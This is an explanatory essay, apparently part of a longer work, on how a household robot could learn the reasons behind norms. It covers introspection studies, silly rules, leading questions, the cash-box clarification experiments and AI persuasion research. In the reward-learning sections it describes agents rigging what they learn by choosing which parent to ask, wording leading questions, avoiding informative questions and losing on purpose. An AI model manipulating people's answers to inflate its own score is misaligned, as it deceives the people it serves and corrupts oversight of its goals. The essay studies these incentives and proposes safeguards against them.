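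If people can't say why an act is wrong, it might help to ask what they would think of someone who did it. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people struggled less often to justify a judgement of the person than a judgement of the act. A host who can't say what is wrong with wearing shoes indoors may be able to say what they would think of a guest who kept them on. The answer "That they don't respect us" would suggest that the rule is a custom. But the study used shocking stories, which are very different from manners, so the robot should treat this question as one more thing to try.

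### A purpose that nobody knows

People in these experiments misjudged their own minds, but a norm can also have a purpose that none of its followers could discover by introspection. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* excerpts a chapter in which the evolutionary biologist Joseph Henrich gives the example of cassava. Bitter varieties of this root release cyanide when eaten, and Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon spend about a quarter of their day making them safe to eat. They scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, starch and fibre, then boil the liquid for a drink and leave the rest for two more days before baking it.

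Boiling cassava alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness, but it would not prevent chronic poisoning, which can cause goitre and paralysis after years of eating cassava that tastes fine. Henrich imagines a mother who decides that the procedure is meant to remove bitterness and drops every step that isn't needed for that. The food still tastes good, and she has more time for her children. Years later the family falls ill, and nobody connects the illness with the missing steps.

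Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, doubt that the Tukanoans follow the procedure on faith. The laborious early steps have obvious benefits, since they remove the bitterness and prevent violent sickness. The last step is a wait that takes little effort. They asked Darna Dufour, who did most of the primary research, whether the wait changed the taste, and she replied that it gives the bread a slight sourdough flavour and a texture people prefer. Mercier and Morin concede that the Tukanoans may have acquired this taste from eating bread made the traditional way, and they propose a tasting test with people from other cultures to find out.

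If they are right, a robot that asked why would get a sincere and accurate answer that would be dangerous to act on. If the cook said that the bread has to stand for two days because it tastes better, a helpful robot might add a souring agent and bake it the same afternoon. She does wait for the taste, but the wait also removes the last of the cyanide.

People can also give false explanations for useful practices. Naskapi hunters in Labrador heated a caribou's shoulder blade and read the cracks as a map of where to hunt. Caribou avoid places where they have met hunters before, so Henrich suggests that the ritual helped by making the hunters' choice of place nearly random. A robot that tested the hunters' belief that the bone points to caribou would find it false and might advise them to drop the practice.

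People also often understand only part of why a practice works. In interviews, skilled bow-makers among the Hadza, foragers who hunt with bows, understood some of the mechanical trade-offs in their designs but not others. The ASU News article *Can technology improve even though people don’t understand what they are doing?* (2019) reports experimental work suggesting that practices can improve over time without such understanding.

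All this makes "no one can say" weak evidence that a norm is useless. Suppose a robot gives a norm a 0.7 probability of being useful. Followers fail to explain useful norms half the time and useless ones 80% of the time. If nobody can explain this one, the probability that it is useful becomes

(0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.59.

The robot has learned something, but not enough to skip steps. It should be especially cautious about skipping them when the harm would be delayed or permanent. It can also look for the reason outside the group that follows the norm. A chemist with a cyanide test would be able to show whether the two-day wait is necessary, and a language model trained on Dufour's papers might too.

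None of this means a robot must defend every tradition. Practices that help a group survive need not be moral, truthful or pleasant, as the University of Notre Dame page notes. The page also cites John Stuart Mill's warning that people who follow a practice without knowing why hold "a dead dogma, not a living truth".

### Silly rules

Some norms have no hidden benefit of this sort. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls a rule "silly" if a person who follows it gives nobody else a direct material payoff. Dress codes fit this definition, but speed limits don't. People who follow a silly rule may still care about it a great deal.

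They illustrate this with the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. The men use only dark feathers, which they smoke over a grill, and they keep the finished arrows warm. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine. A robot that learned to make arrows by looking for what helps them fly would leave most of this out. But others mock the one man who uses bright feathers and makes his arrows much too long, and he doesn't socialize with the rest of the village.

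The paper uses a model to show how such rules could still be useful to a group. Each member either always punishes violations or never does, and members don't know how common punishers are. Every interaction involves a potential victim, a bystander and an outsider, who obeys the rule only if the bystander is a punisher. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 point if the outsider obeys and loses 1 otherwise. Under a silly rule, the victim gets nothing either way. Punishers lose a little each time to signal that they would punish. Anyone can quit the group, and leaving that loss aside, membership is worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers.

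Members estimate the share of punishers as

α / (α + β),

where α and β count the punishers and non-punishers they have met, added to starting values that represent earlier experience. In a settled group the starting values are 30 and 20, which gives 0.6, and meeting one non-punisher lowers this only to 0.59. After a shock to confidence the values are 1.2 and 0.8. The estimate is still 0.6, but a single non-punisher now lowers it to 0.4, and the member has grounds to leave a group that is in fact worth belonging to.

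Silly rules give members more chances to watch one another when little is at stake. When nine rules in ten are silly, a member meets ten bystanders for each interaction that involves real gains or losses. In simulations with a low signalling cost, about 75% of the groups with this many silly rules survived the shock for 250 time steps, and they kept an average of 50 of their 100 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. When the true share of punishers was only 40%, so that people were better off leaving, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner.

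Silly rules made groups more likely to collapse when signalling was more burdensome, or when members were already confident about how many punishers there were. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extended the idea to agents that learn by reinforcement. Simulations like these show that arbitrary rules can stabilize a group, but they don't show that the Awá rules or table manners survive for that reason.

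Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn of two mistakes a system could make if it ignored the distinction. It might expect dress codes to vary as little from place to place as rules against dangerous driving. It might also treat every rule it sees enforced as equally important, and so relax them all equally when it can't follow them all. If paramedics need to get in, a robot should put keeping the stairs clear ahead of making sure the shoes on the rack face the right way.

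Asking why helps little with a silly rule. Even a host who had read the paper and answered "it shows us who enforces our rules" would be giving a reason that fits every silly rule equally well. The robot couldn't learn from it whether sandals count as shoes. To learn that, it needs people's judgments on particular cases, or it needs to see how people react.

Current language models have difficulty even with this. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) had a newcomer join other models in discussing hard exam questions. The others enforced a hidden, arbitrary norm, such as including a certain symbol, and withheld their reasoning from anyone who broke it. Some also had quirks that nobody enforced. Models that followed the norm better also copied more of the quirks. The researchers then limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the others long quirks, such as writing a sonnet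 before answering. The newcomer knew about the limit but kept copying the quirks, and it did worse on both the questions and the norm. With the strongest model, Gemma 4 31B, both scores fell by more than half. Children, by contrast, copy pointless actions less when copying puts them at a disadvantage.

Wynn and colleagues suggest that systems should work out whether the group would have punished a response that lacked a particular behaviour. A household robot can ask, "Would anyone mind if a guest put their hat somewhere else?"

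### When residents disagree

Suppose two people share a flat and both take off their shoes at the door, one to keep out dirt and the other to avoid noise. A visitor can't walk without shoes, and the robot has three pairs to lend. In the table, a positive score means a resident would approve, and a negative score means they would object.

| Pair | Resident who minds dirt | Resident who minds noise | Average |
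|---|---|---|---|
| Clean wooden clogs | 2 | −10 | −4 |
| Muddy felt slippers | −10 | 2 | −4 |
| Slightly muddy, fairly hard trainers | −3 | −3 | −3 |

A robot that averages the scores lends the trainers, which both residents object to. Lending them isn't an absurd choice, because averaging never picks an option when there is another available one that everyone prefers. The residents might accept it as a compromise if they knew they disagreed. But if the robot told them "this is what your norm requires," it would be wrong according to both of them.

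It works better to keep both reasons. The robot checks each option against dirt and noise separately, acts without asking if an option passes both tests, and asks for a verdict if none does. It might also suggest that the flat buy clean felt slippers, which would satisfy everyone. This approach resembles that of *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), which treats many rules as stored results of what the people affected would agree to, so that a system can return to that agreement when circumstances change. The drawback is that each added reason rules out more options, and if a third resident cares about custom, no pair of shoes passes.

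Deferring to whoever has authority over the space is quicker. The resident who minds dirt can let a guest wear clogs in the resident's own bedroom if the floor there is carpeted, and a landlord may decide for the hall. But having the authority to decide does not make the decision a good one, since it can affect people who have no authority over the flat, such as the downstairs neighbour who hears all the footsteps.

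The robot can also follow the norm as it has observed it and ask every guest to take their shoes off. Both residents endorse this on ordinary visits, and the robot doesn't need to know why. It is a good default when complying is easy for a guest, or when there is no time to ask. It works badly for a visitor who can't walk without shoes, and cases like this are why the reasons are worth knowing. A sensible robot would therefore follow the observed norm until it meets a case where the residents' reasons conflict, and then ask the person entitled to decide that case.

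### Checking an answer

The robot can test a stated reason by asking about a specific case. Suppose the host says "dirt". As in the earlier example of a host who is right 60% of the time, the robot now gives dirt a probability of 0.75, custom 0.15 and noise 0.10. It then asks whether clean hard-soled shoes may stay on, and expects the host's answer to be right 90% of the time.

| Host's verdict | Dirt | Custom | Noise |
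|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| No | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

One contradictory verdict is enough to make custom the most likely reason, but the calculation assumes that the host judges the shoes without being influenced by the reason they gave. A host who has just said "dirt" may say yes to stay consistent, much as the people in the park defended what they thought were their own opinions. The robot would learn more by asking for the verdict before the reason, or by waiting until a guest arrives in such shoes.

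Asking several people helps only if they make different mistakes. If three residents independently say "dirt", and each is right 60% of the time, the probability of dirt rises from 0.5 to 0.96. If all three are repeating the explanation that sounds most plausible, as Nisbett and Wilson's account would predict, the first answer raises it to 0.75 and the other two add nothing. Real households probably fall somewhere in between. If the residents give different answers, they might have different reasons or might be making different guesses about a shared one. Asking each of them about the same few cases would help to tell which.

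When people explain a norm badly but judge cases well, the robot can ask them to judge cases instead of asking for the reason. This suits silly rules and people who are sure of a judgement but can't defend it. But the robot will have to ask again as new kinds of case come up.

A robot that treats people's answers as noisy evidence needs a rough estimate of how noisy they are, and the experiments do little to help with this. Nisbett and Wilson measured whether people could identify what had influenced them, and Hall and colleagues measured whether people noticed that their answers had changed. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* set out to measure whether people recognize the arguments that led to their choices. The robot instead needs to know how often a person's stated reason predicts that person's own verdicts on later cases. It could estimate this for its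 own household by recording each reason, using it to predict the next few verdicts, and counting the correct predictions.

Even perfect agreement between the cook's reason and her verdicts would not have protected the Tukanoan family. She says the bread stands for two days because of the taste, and she would judge any loaf by its taste. A robot that checked only whether her reason matched her verdicts would become more and more confident that it could skip the wait.

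## Questions that lead the answer or weaken the norm

A robot's question can change the answer it is trying to learn. A robot that compares the cook's reason with her verdicts assumes that both existed before it asked. Suppose a household takes off its shoes because of the neighbour downstairs, and the robot asks the host, in front of a guest, "It's only about dirt, isn't it?"

The host might say yes to be agreeable while still thinking about the neighbour, so the host's stated reason would be biased. Or the host might decide that dirt is the better reason and start letting in guests with clean hard-soled shoes. In that case the question would have changed the host's attitude. Whatever the host thinks, the guest may also conclude from the question that the rule is negotiable.

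These effects show up in different places. A neutral question from someone else the next day might reveal the biased report. The changed attitude would show in the host's later decisions. The third effect can occur in people the robot never questioned.

A leading question pushes the answer one way through its wording, its framing or the choice of respondent. Leading questions are the usual cause of biased reports, but even a neutral question can change an attitude or make a norm look negotiable.

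### How wording biases a report

Logically equivalent questions can get different answers. Rugg (1941) asked some people whether the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should allow them. Among those with an opinion, 54% of the first group would forbid the speeches, but 75% of the second group would not allow them. "Forbid" sounds harsher than "not allow", so fewer people agree to it. A robot may therefore conclude that a norm against shoes indoors is weaker if it asks "Do you forbid shoes indoors?" than if it asks "Do you allow shoes indoors?"

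A chatbot can add to the problem because it responds to each answer. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a video of a crime and then questioned them about it. Some people were asked five misleading questions among the others, either on a survey form or by a chatbot. A chatbot built on a language model produced 1.7 times as many false memories as the form, and over three times as many as in a group asked no misleading questions. The chatbot also affirmed people's answers, so the experiment shows what a bad interviewer can do rather than what chatbots usually do. A household robot could make the same mistake by replying "That makes sense, dirt is a real problem" before the host has finished thinking.

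The robot can also bias a report by choosing what to ask about, for example by asking about only one feature, or by choosing whom to ask. If one resident minds dirt and another minds noise, even a neutral question will get a different reason for the household's norm from each of them.

### Giving reasons can change the attitude

In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts had ranked. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it. Their ratings correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.11 on average, compared with 0.55 for students who had not listed reasons. In a second experiment, students who analysed their reasons were less likely to choose the college courses that earlier students had rated highly.

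Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people think of reasons that are easy to put into words, then adjust their attitude to fit. Agreement with experts is an imperfect measure of a good choice, since a student may like a jam that experts don't. A later study by Wilson and colleagues (1993) avoided this problem by asking participants how they felt about a poster they had chosen to take home. Those who had analysed their reasons before choosing were less satisfied with it weeks later. This supports the explanation but doesn't repeat the original experiments, and the jam study was small.

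If the same thing happens with norms, asking people why they hold a norm could make their answer true. Suppose a host who has never thought about the shoe rule says "dirt", because dirt is easy to mention, and from then on judges shoes by how clean they are. When the robot later checks that reason against the host's verdicts, the two agree, but only because the robot asked. This is another reason to get some verdicts before asking why.

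The jam and poster studies concerned personal tastes, but other people help keep a norm in place. For example, a host who privately changes their mind about a household rule on shoes may have a partner who still supports it.

### How much an AI can change people's views

Research on political persuasion gives some idea of how large these effects might be, although it tests arguments rather than questions. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

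Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. A slight slant in a robot's occasional remarks may therefore matter much less than one long discussion of why the household has a rule. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla point out that chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. But a robot that asks for the reason behind a norm starts a conversation about it, although the host can cut it short.

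These figures are less reassuring about biased reports, because a leading question can get a false answer without changing anyone's attitude, and the robot will still act on that answer.

An AI can also change someone's mind without trying to. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI that had no instruction to change their minds but could offer facts and counterarguments. Their belief fell by an average of 11.6 points, about as much as when the AI was trying to persuade them. The effect was much weaker when researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument. So a robot that introduces its question with "The flat below has been empty for years" may change the host's view even if it is only asking for the reason. It could ask first and mention the empty flat afterwards.

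People can also become less sure of a view without adopting a different one. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI about housing, immigration and economic policy lowered people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days. The researchers found no evidence that the AI could strengthen people's attitudes. Those conversations were meant to influence people, so they don't show that simply asking why has the same effect. But a household could begin to doubt a norm even if nobody there can name a better one.

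### Asking which cash box to steal

In Jackson and Williams (2020), *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, a person arrives at an office and learns from a robot that nobody else is there. The person decides they deserve a bonus and tells the robot to steal the cash box. The office has two cash boxes, so the robot asks whether the person means the green one or the red one.

The robot's rules forbid stealing, so it would have refused to take either box. It asked which one because most robots that can request clarification do so as soon as they notice an ambiguity, before they consider whether the request is acceptable. This saves time when someone wants a mug or a notebook, but when someone asks the robot to steal, the question suggests that it is willing.

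Jackson and Williams explain the implication with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which people assume that a cooperative speaker says only what is relevant and asks for no more information than they need. The colour of the box is irrelevant if the robot is going to refuse anyway, so a listener who assumes the question has a point will conclude that at least one answer would lead the robot to steal. Considering the value of information leads to the same conclusion, since the question would be worthless to a robot that had already decided not to steal.

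An invented calculation shows how strong the implication can be. Suppose an observer gives a 0.1 probability that the robot would steal. The observer thinks a willing robot would ask "which one?" 90% of the time, and an unwilling robot only 5% of the time. After hearing the question, the observer's probability that the robot is willing becomes

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.67.

Refusing to take the green box afterwards wouldn't fully correct this impression, since the robot might still be willing to take the red one.

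### Observers who came to see the act as more permissible

Three earlier studies tested whether such a question changes people's own view of the act, as well as their view of the robot. In the first (Williams, Jackson and Lockshin, 2018, *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues*), 47 people read about two important laboratory computers and a robot with some ethical training. They rated how permissible it would be for the robot to destroy one of the computers, from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible). They then imagined telling the robot to destroy the computer and hearing it ask whether they meant the one on the left or the right. Their average rating rose from 2.38 to 3.83, and their estimate of how permissible the robot would think it rose from 3.13 to 4.62.

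That study had no control group, so answering the same question twice could have caused some of the change. *Robot: Asker of Questions and Changer of Norms?* (Jackson and Williams, 2018) added a control group. About half of the 60 new participants read the same exchange about destroying a computer, and the rest read one in which the person asked the robot to inspect a computer. The ratings rose more among those who read about destroying the computer.

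Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, then showed 58 people videos of a real humanoid robot called Pepper. This time the person in the video asked the robot either to knock over a computer or to inspect one. Participants' own ratings of knocking one over rose by about one standard deviation more in the group that saw the request to knock it over, a large effect. These participants only watched someone else talk to the robot, yet they responded much like the earlier participants, who had imagined giving the order themselves. A guest who overhears a question at the door may therefore be as susceptible as the host.

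Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the two groups heard different requests as well as different questions, so hearing a person ask for a computer to be knocked over might have been enough to make it seem more acceptable. Participants may also have drawn a reasonable conclusion about the facts, for example that the computers weren't important, and changed their minds about this particular computer without caring any less about damage to property. The studies measured only what people reported immediately afterwards, so they don't show how long the effect lasts or whether it influences behaviour.

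### Judging every interpretation before asking

In the cash-box paper's solution, the robot does the moral reasoning before it replies. When a request is ambiguous, the robot lists the possible interpretations and simulates carrying out each one in a copy of its world model. It rejects any that would require a forbidden action, lead to a forbidden state or be impossible. Its reply depends on how many interpretations are left.

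| Acceptable interpretations | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Explains why it can't carry out any of them | "Destroy the notebook", when it may not destroy anything |
| One | States that it assumes this is what the person meant, and starts | "Get the vase", when it may carry the plastic vase but not the fragile one |
| Two or more | Asks which of these the person meant | "Get the notebook", when it may fetch either the red or the green one |

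The robot therefore never offers a forbidden act as an option. It may choose the wrong vase, but it will have checked that fetching it is acceptable. Jackson and Williams suggest asking for confirmation when a wrong assumption could do serious damage.

They tested the method on 80 people, who each watched one of two versions of the cash-box video. In one, the robot asked which box to steal. In the other, it gave the new method's response, saying that it couldn't steal either box because "steal" is a forbidden action.

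The Bayes factors below show how many times more probable the results are if the predicted difference exists than if it doesn't. They measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the difference.

| Prediction about the robot that refused | Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| People would think it more intelligent | 797.6 |
| People would find its response more appropriate | 7,691.4 |
| People would be less likely to think that it considers the theft permissible | 12,924.4 |
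| People would themselves consider the theft less permissible | 18.7 |

The evidence that the question misleads people about the robot is overwhelming. The evidence for people's own judgement of the act is weaker but still strong. Someone who had given the last prediction a 50% chance of being true should now give it about 95%.

Both groups in this experiment heard the same request to steal, which removes the main problem with the earlier experiments. But no group heard the request without a reply, and nobody rated the theft before watching, so the difference could have arisen because the question weakened the norm, the refusal strengthened it, or both. Jackson and Williams therefore conclude that their method reinforced the norm "or at least avoided weakening" it. In a later journal version, Jackson and Williams (2022) also note that the video ended before the robot would have refused to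 steal the chosen box. They expect that showing that refusal would have narrowed the gap between the groups without closing it.

The method depends on a list of forbidden acts, and a robot still learning a household's norms doesn't have one. If the host says "Give her the shoes" and there are two pairs in the hall, the robot can't rule out the hard-soled pair until it knows whether the norm is about noise. So it has to ask about acts that may turn out to be forbidden.

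### Whether asking why has the same effect

All these experiments used questions about which object the person meant. None tested a why-question such as "Why is stealing forbidden?", so the effect of such questions on the norm remains unknown.

There are reasons to expect a weaker effect from asking why. "Why is stealing forbidden?" restates the norm by presupposing that stealing is forbidden, whereas "Which cash box?" presupposes that the robot may steal one of them. A robot might also want the reason so it can follow the norm in an unfamiliar case or explain it to a guest.

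But listeners will also wonder why someone is asking this question, and one plausible reason is to find an exception. A new employee who asks about the expenses policy during training seems conscientious, but one who asks just after a colleague has suggested a false claim seems open to making one. Timing probably matters for robots as well. If Pepper answered the order to steal with "Why is stealing forbidden?", an observer might well think that it would steal if the answer weren't good enough.

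Whether a question weakens a norm may also depend on the type of norm. Most people can think of a reason against theft, so a robot's question is unlikely to put that rule in doubt. But a household custom may depend on nobody asking people to defend it. If a robot asks why shoes come off and the host has no answer, a guest might conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the rule is pointless.

A verdict question such as "May she keep them on?" implies that the robot will allow it if the host agrees. At the door this is true and harmless, since the host has the authority to make exceptions. It would be more worrying if the robot asked a colleague at the office, "May I take the cash box?"

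Researchers could test why-questions by adding three groups to the cash-box experiment. The first would see the request with no reply, which would provide the missing baseline. The second would hear the robot ask why stealing is forbidden, and the third would hear it refuse first and then ask why. Repeating the experiment with the shoe rule would show whether the results also hold for customs.

### Choosing which parent to ask

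So far the robot has led people by accident, but it could also have an incentive to lead them if designers score it by whatever goal it ends up learning. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020), a child who is unsure whether to become a banker or a doctor asks one parent and adopts the answer as a goal. Becoming a banker yields a reward of 10 and becoming a doctor yields 1, because it is easier to do well as a banker.

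Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". A child who wants as much reward as possible will ask the mother. The child learns nothing about which career is right, because the child chose the goal by choosing which parent to ask.

The formal version starts with a history, meaning the full record of what an agent did and observed. A learning process assigns a probability to each reward function R, given the history. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and its value is

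V(policy) = Σ P(history | policy) × [Σ P(R | history) × R(history)].

The policy affects this value in two ways. It changes what happens, and therefore the agent's score under each reward function. It also changes the history the agent learns from, and therefore which reward function applies. An agent that maximizes V will use both effects.

A learning process is riggable if the agent's policy can change the average reward function that it expects to learn:

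expected reward function = Σ P(history | policy) × [Σ P(R | history) × R].

If this average is the same for every policy, the process is unriggable. A stronger condition is that the process should be uninfluenceable, which means that facts about the world determine the right reward function and the agent's actions only help it discover those facts:

P(R | history) = Σ P(R | world) × P(world | history),

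where the sum runs over the possible worlds. The same question to a parent can fall into any of these categories, depending on what the child expects to hear.

| What the child expects | Type of learning | Effect of choosing a parent |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, with "banker" and "doctor" equally likely | Uninfluenceable | None, since either parent reveals the same fact |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable | Can change the answer, but not the chance of hearing "banker" |
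| The mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor" | Riggable | Decides the answer |

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the reverse also holds, in terms of the expected reward function, if the set of possible worlds is large enough. If the set is too small, an unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In their example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess and which side it should want to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap which goal goes with which side. The chance of learning either goal stays at one half, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, the agent is rewarded when its opponent wins, which is much easier to achieve because the agent can lose on purpose.

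A riggable process can even make an agent choose an action that is worse under every goal it is considering. Suppose asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father yields 1. But asking her lowers the banker's reward from 10 to 9 and the doctor's from 1 to 0.

### Pointless questions and avoided ones

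Armstrong and colleagues built this example into a small grid. The agent can walk north to money, which is worth 10 to a banker, or south to a stethoscope, which is worth 1 to a doctor. The father stands one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the agent's reward, and an agent that asks neither parent gives each career a weight of one half.

They compared this agent with a second one whose goal is always whatever the mother would say if the agent went to her. They treated her answer as correct when scoring both agents.

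| Expected answers | What the first agent does | Reward it counts | Its correct reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the agent already knows what the mother will say but walks over to ask anyway, because only hearing her answer makes "banker" its official goal. In the second, it knows that either parent would say "doctor" and avoids them both, because it can count the money as worth half of 10 as long as it doesn't ask. The agent makes these mistakes because hearing an answer changes how it scores itself. A robot that used the value-of-information formula to decide whether to ask would not make them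 if it treated the host's reason as a fact to discover.

### When a leading question pays

An AI can also steer an answer by how it words the question, and it has the same incentive to do so. A simplified version of the shoe problem shows this. Suppose the reason is either dirt or custom, with probability 0.5 each. Scrubbing the floor after a visit is worth 4 to the host whatever the reason, since it takes up the robot's evening. Leaving the floor alone is worth 9 if the reason is custom and −6 if it is dirt.

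The robot can ask an open question, which always gets the true reason, or a leading one: "It's just a custom, isn't it?" Every host whose reason is custom says yes, and so do 60% of those whose reason is dirt. The robot then hears "custom" with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8.

| Question | Score under the reason it hears | Real value to the host |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 4 = 6.5 | 6.5 |
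| Leading | 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.0 | 0.5 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.3 × (−6) = 3.5 |

If designers score the robot by the reason it hears, it gains 1.5 points by asking the host a leading question, and the host loses 3. Training that rewards a higher score would favour the leading question even if the robot didn't want to deceive anyone and nobody, including the robot, had noticed why the question works.

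The incentive reverses if the robot assumes that its question can't change the reason behind the norm and treats the answer as evidence of what that reason is. After a yes to the leading question, it puts the probability that the reason is dirt at 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. Leaving the floor alone is then worth 0.625 × 9 − 0.375 × 6 ≈ 3.4 points, and scrubbing it is worth 4, so the robot scrubs. It would also scrub after a no, so the leading question is worth nothing to it, while the open question is worth 2.5 points.

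This works only if the robot knows how much its wording affects people. If it believed that hosts tell the truth however it phrases the question, it would see no difference between the two questions and would have no reason to avoid the leading one.

### Safeguards

The simplest precaution is to ask open questions. "Why do people take their shoes off here?" doesn't suggest an answer, so it should reduce biased reports. Open questions do less to prevent changes in attitude, since the students in the jam experiment changed their ratings after an open request for reasons. Open answers also need interpretation, and a robot could read "Oh, it's just how we do things" as "custom" because that reading benefits it, even if it never asked a leading question.

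Balanced options leave less room for interpretation. The robot could ask whether the reason is dirt, noise, custom or something else, and vary the order, since position alone influenced people's choice of stockings in Nisbett and Wilson's survey. It could also ask whether the household allows or forbids clean shoes, which avoids choosing between Rugg's two wordings. As with feature queries, though, a host may pick a listed reason instead of giving the real one. Asking the open question first and showing the list only if the answer is unclear would reduce this risk.

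Neither kind of wording stops a robot from choosing the resident whose answer suits it. To prevent this, Armstrong and colleagues define the goal by what would have happened under a fixed policy. They compare three instructions that tell an agent to maximize a reward written in an envelope. If the instruction refers to what someone wrote an hour ago, the agent can't influence the reward. If it refers to what will be written in an hour, the agent can write the reward itself. If it refers to what someone would have written in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the agent again can't influence the reward.

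Under the fixed policy, the second agent in the grid went straight to the mother, so the remedy in effect fixed who would be asked. A household could do the same by naming one resident, or by requiring the robot to ask everyone. This removes the robot's gain from choosing whom to ask, but it doesn't show that the mother's advice is better than the father's, and somebody still has to decide whose answer counts. The robot could also still choose how to word the question, so designers would have to fix the wording too.

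Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge a larger drawback, which is that designers would have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". This is because a learning process that people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. But households change their norms, sometimes for good reasons that come up in conversation. If the robot points out that the flat below is empty and the host drops the rule, the robot would still enforce it under a strict version of the fixed goal.

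Another approach is to have one program write the question, put it to the host and record the reply, while another decides what to do about the floor. If nothing in the first program's training or score depends on how much work the answer creates, it has no incentive to lead the host towards "custom". The second program shouldn't interpret the reply either, because it could choose the reading that creates less work. Separating the programs doesn't prevent questions from being phrased badly by accident, as happened with the robot that asked which cash box to steal, even though it had nothing to gain from either answer.

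The robot could instead disclose its interest, for example by saying "I'd have less cleaning to do if this were only a custom." The evidence on disclosure is mixed. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them didn't detectably weaken its effect on conspiracy beliefs. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), disclosing the chatbot's persuasive intent and exact instructions before the conversation reduced persuasion on all 60 British policy issues, by at least an estimated 2 points on each. A simple label had little effect. The exact instructions may help because they show people which position the chatbot will argue for. But the two studies covered different subjects, and neither tested whether disclosure protects people from a leading question.

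None of these precautions keeps a question from making the norm seem negotiable. The cash-box experiment suggests that the robot should first say what it will do, as in "I'll keep asking guests to take off their shoes. What is the rule for?" It could also wait until the guests have gone, so that only the host hears the question.

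## The costs of asking too often

Even a neutral question asked at a good moment makes the host stop and answer. The calculations so far represent this interruption as a single penalty, such as 1 for an ordinary interruption or 8 for waking someone. A single penalty is too simple for a robot that asks many questions, because each question can also make the next one less useful.

People often stop answering questions when they are free to. Participants in a study by M R and colleagues stopped after an average of about three to five questions out of a possible 15. Unlike a host with a guest at the door, they had agreed to answer questions.

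A tired host may also answer carelessly. For the visitor with the ankle brace, if the host's mistakes fall evenly on the two wrong reasons, asking why is worth

9.5 × (probability that the host names the true reason) − 3.5.

The value of the next question is 2.2 when the host is right 60% of the time, 1.25 at 50%, and 0.3 at 40%. Suppose the robot first asks where to hang a coat, and the host grows impatient and becomes right only 50% of the time instead of 60%. The coat question has reduced the value of the next question by 0.95, in addition to its own penalty. A robot that values each question separately will overlook this reduction and ask too many trivial questions early in the evening.

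The host may also give up on the robot and deal with the guest in person. If each question carries a 10% risk of that, the risk over five questions is 41%. If the host does give up, the answers already given will not have helped this guest.

### How often a coding agent stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, works in each turn. A turn ends when the agent finishes, asks something or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. In a turn that long, a wrong guess at the start can waste most of the work, but a question halfway through can leave the agent idle until the user comes back.

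Claude Code stopped for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It stopped more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reasons for Claude Code's stops and for users' interruptions were as follows.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
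| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | They had changed their requirements | 5% |

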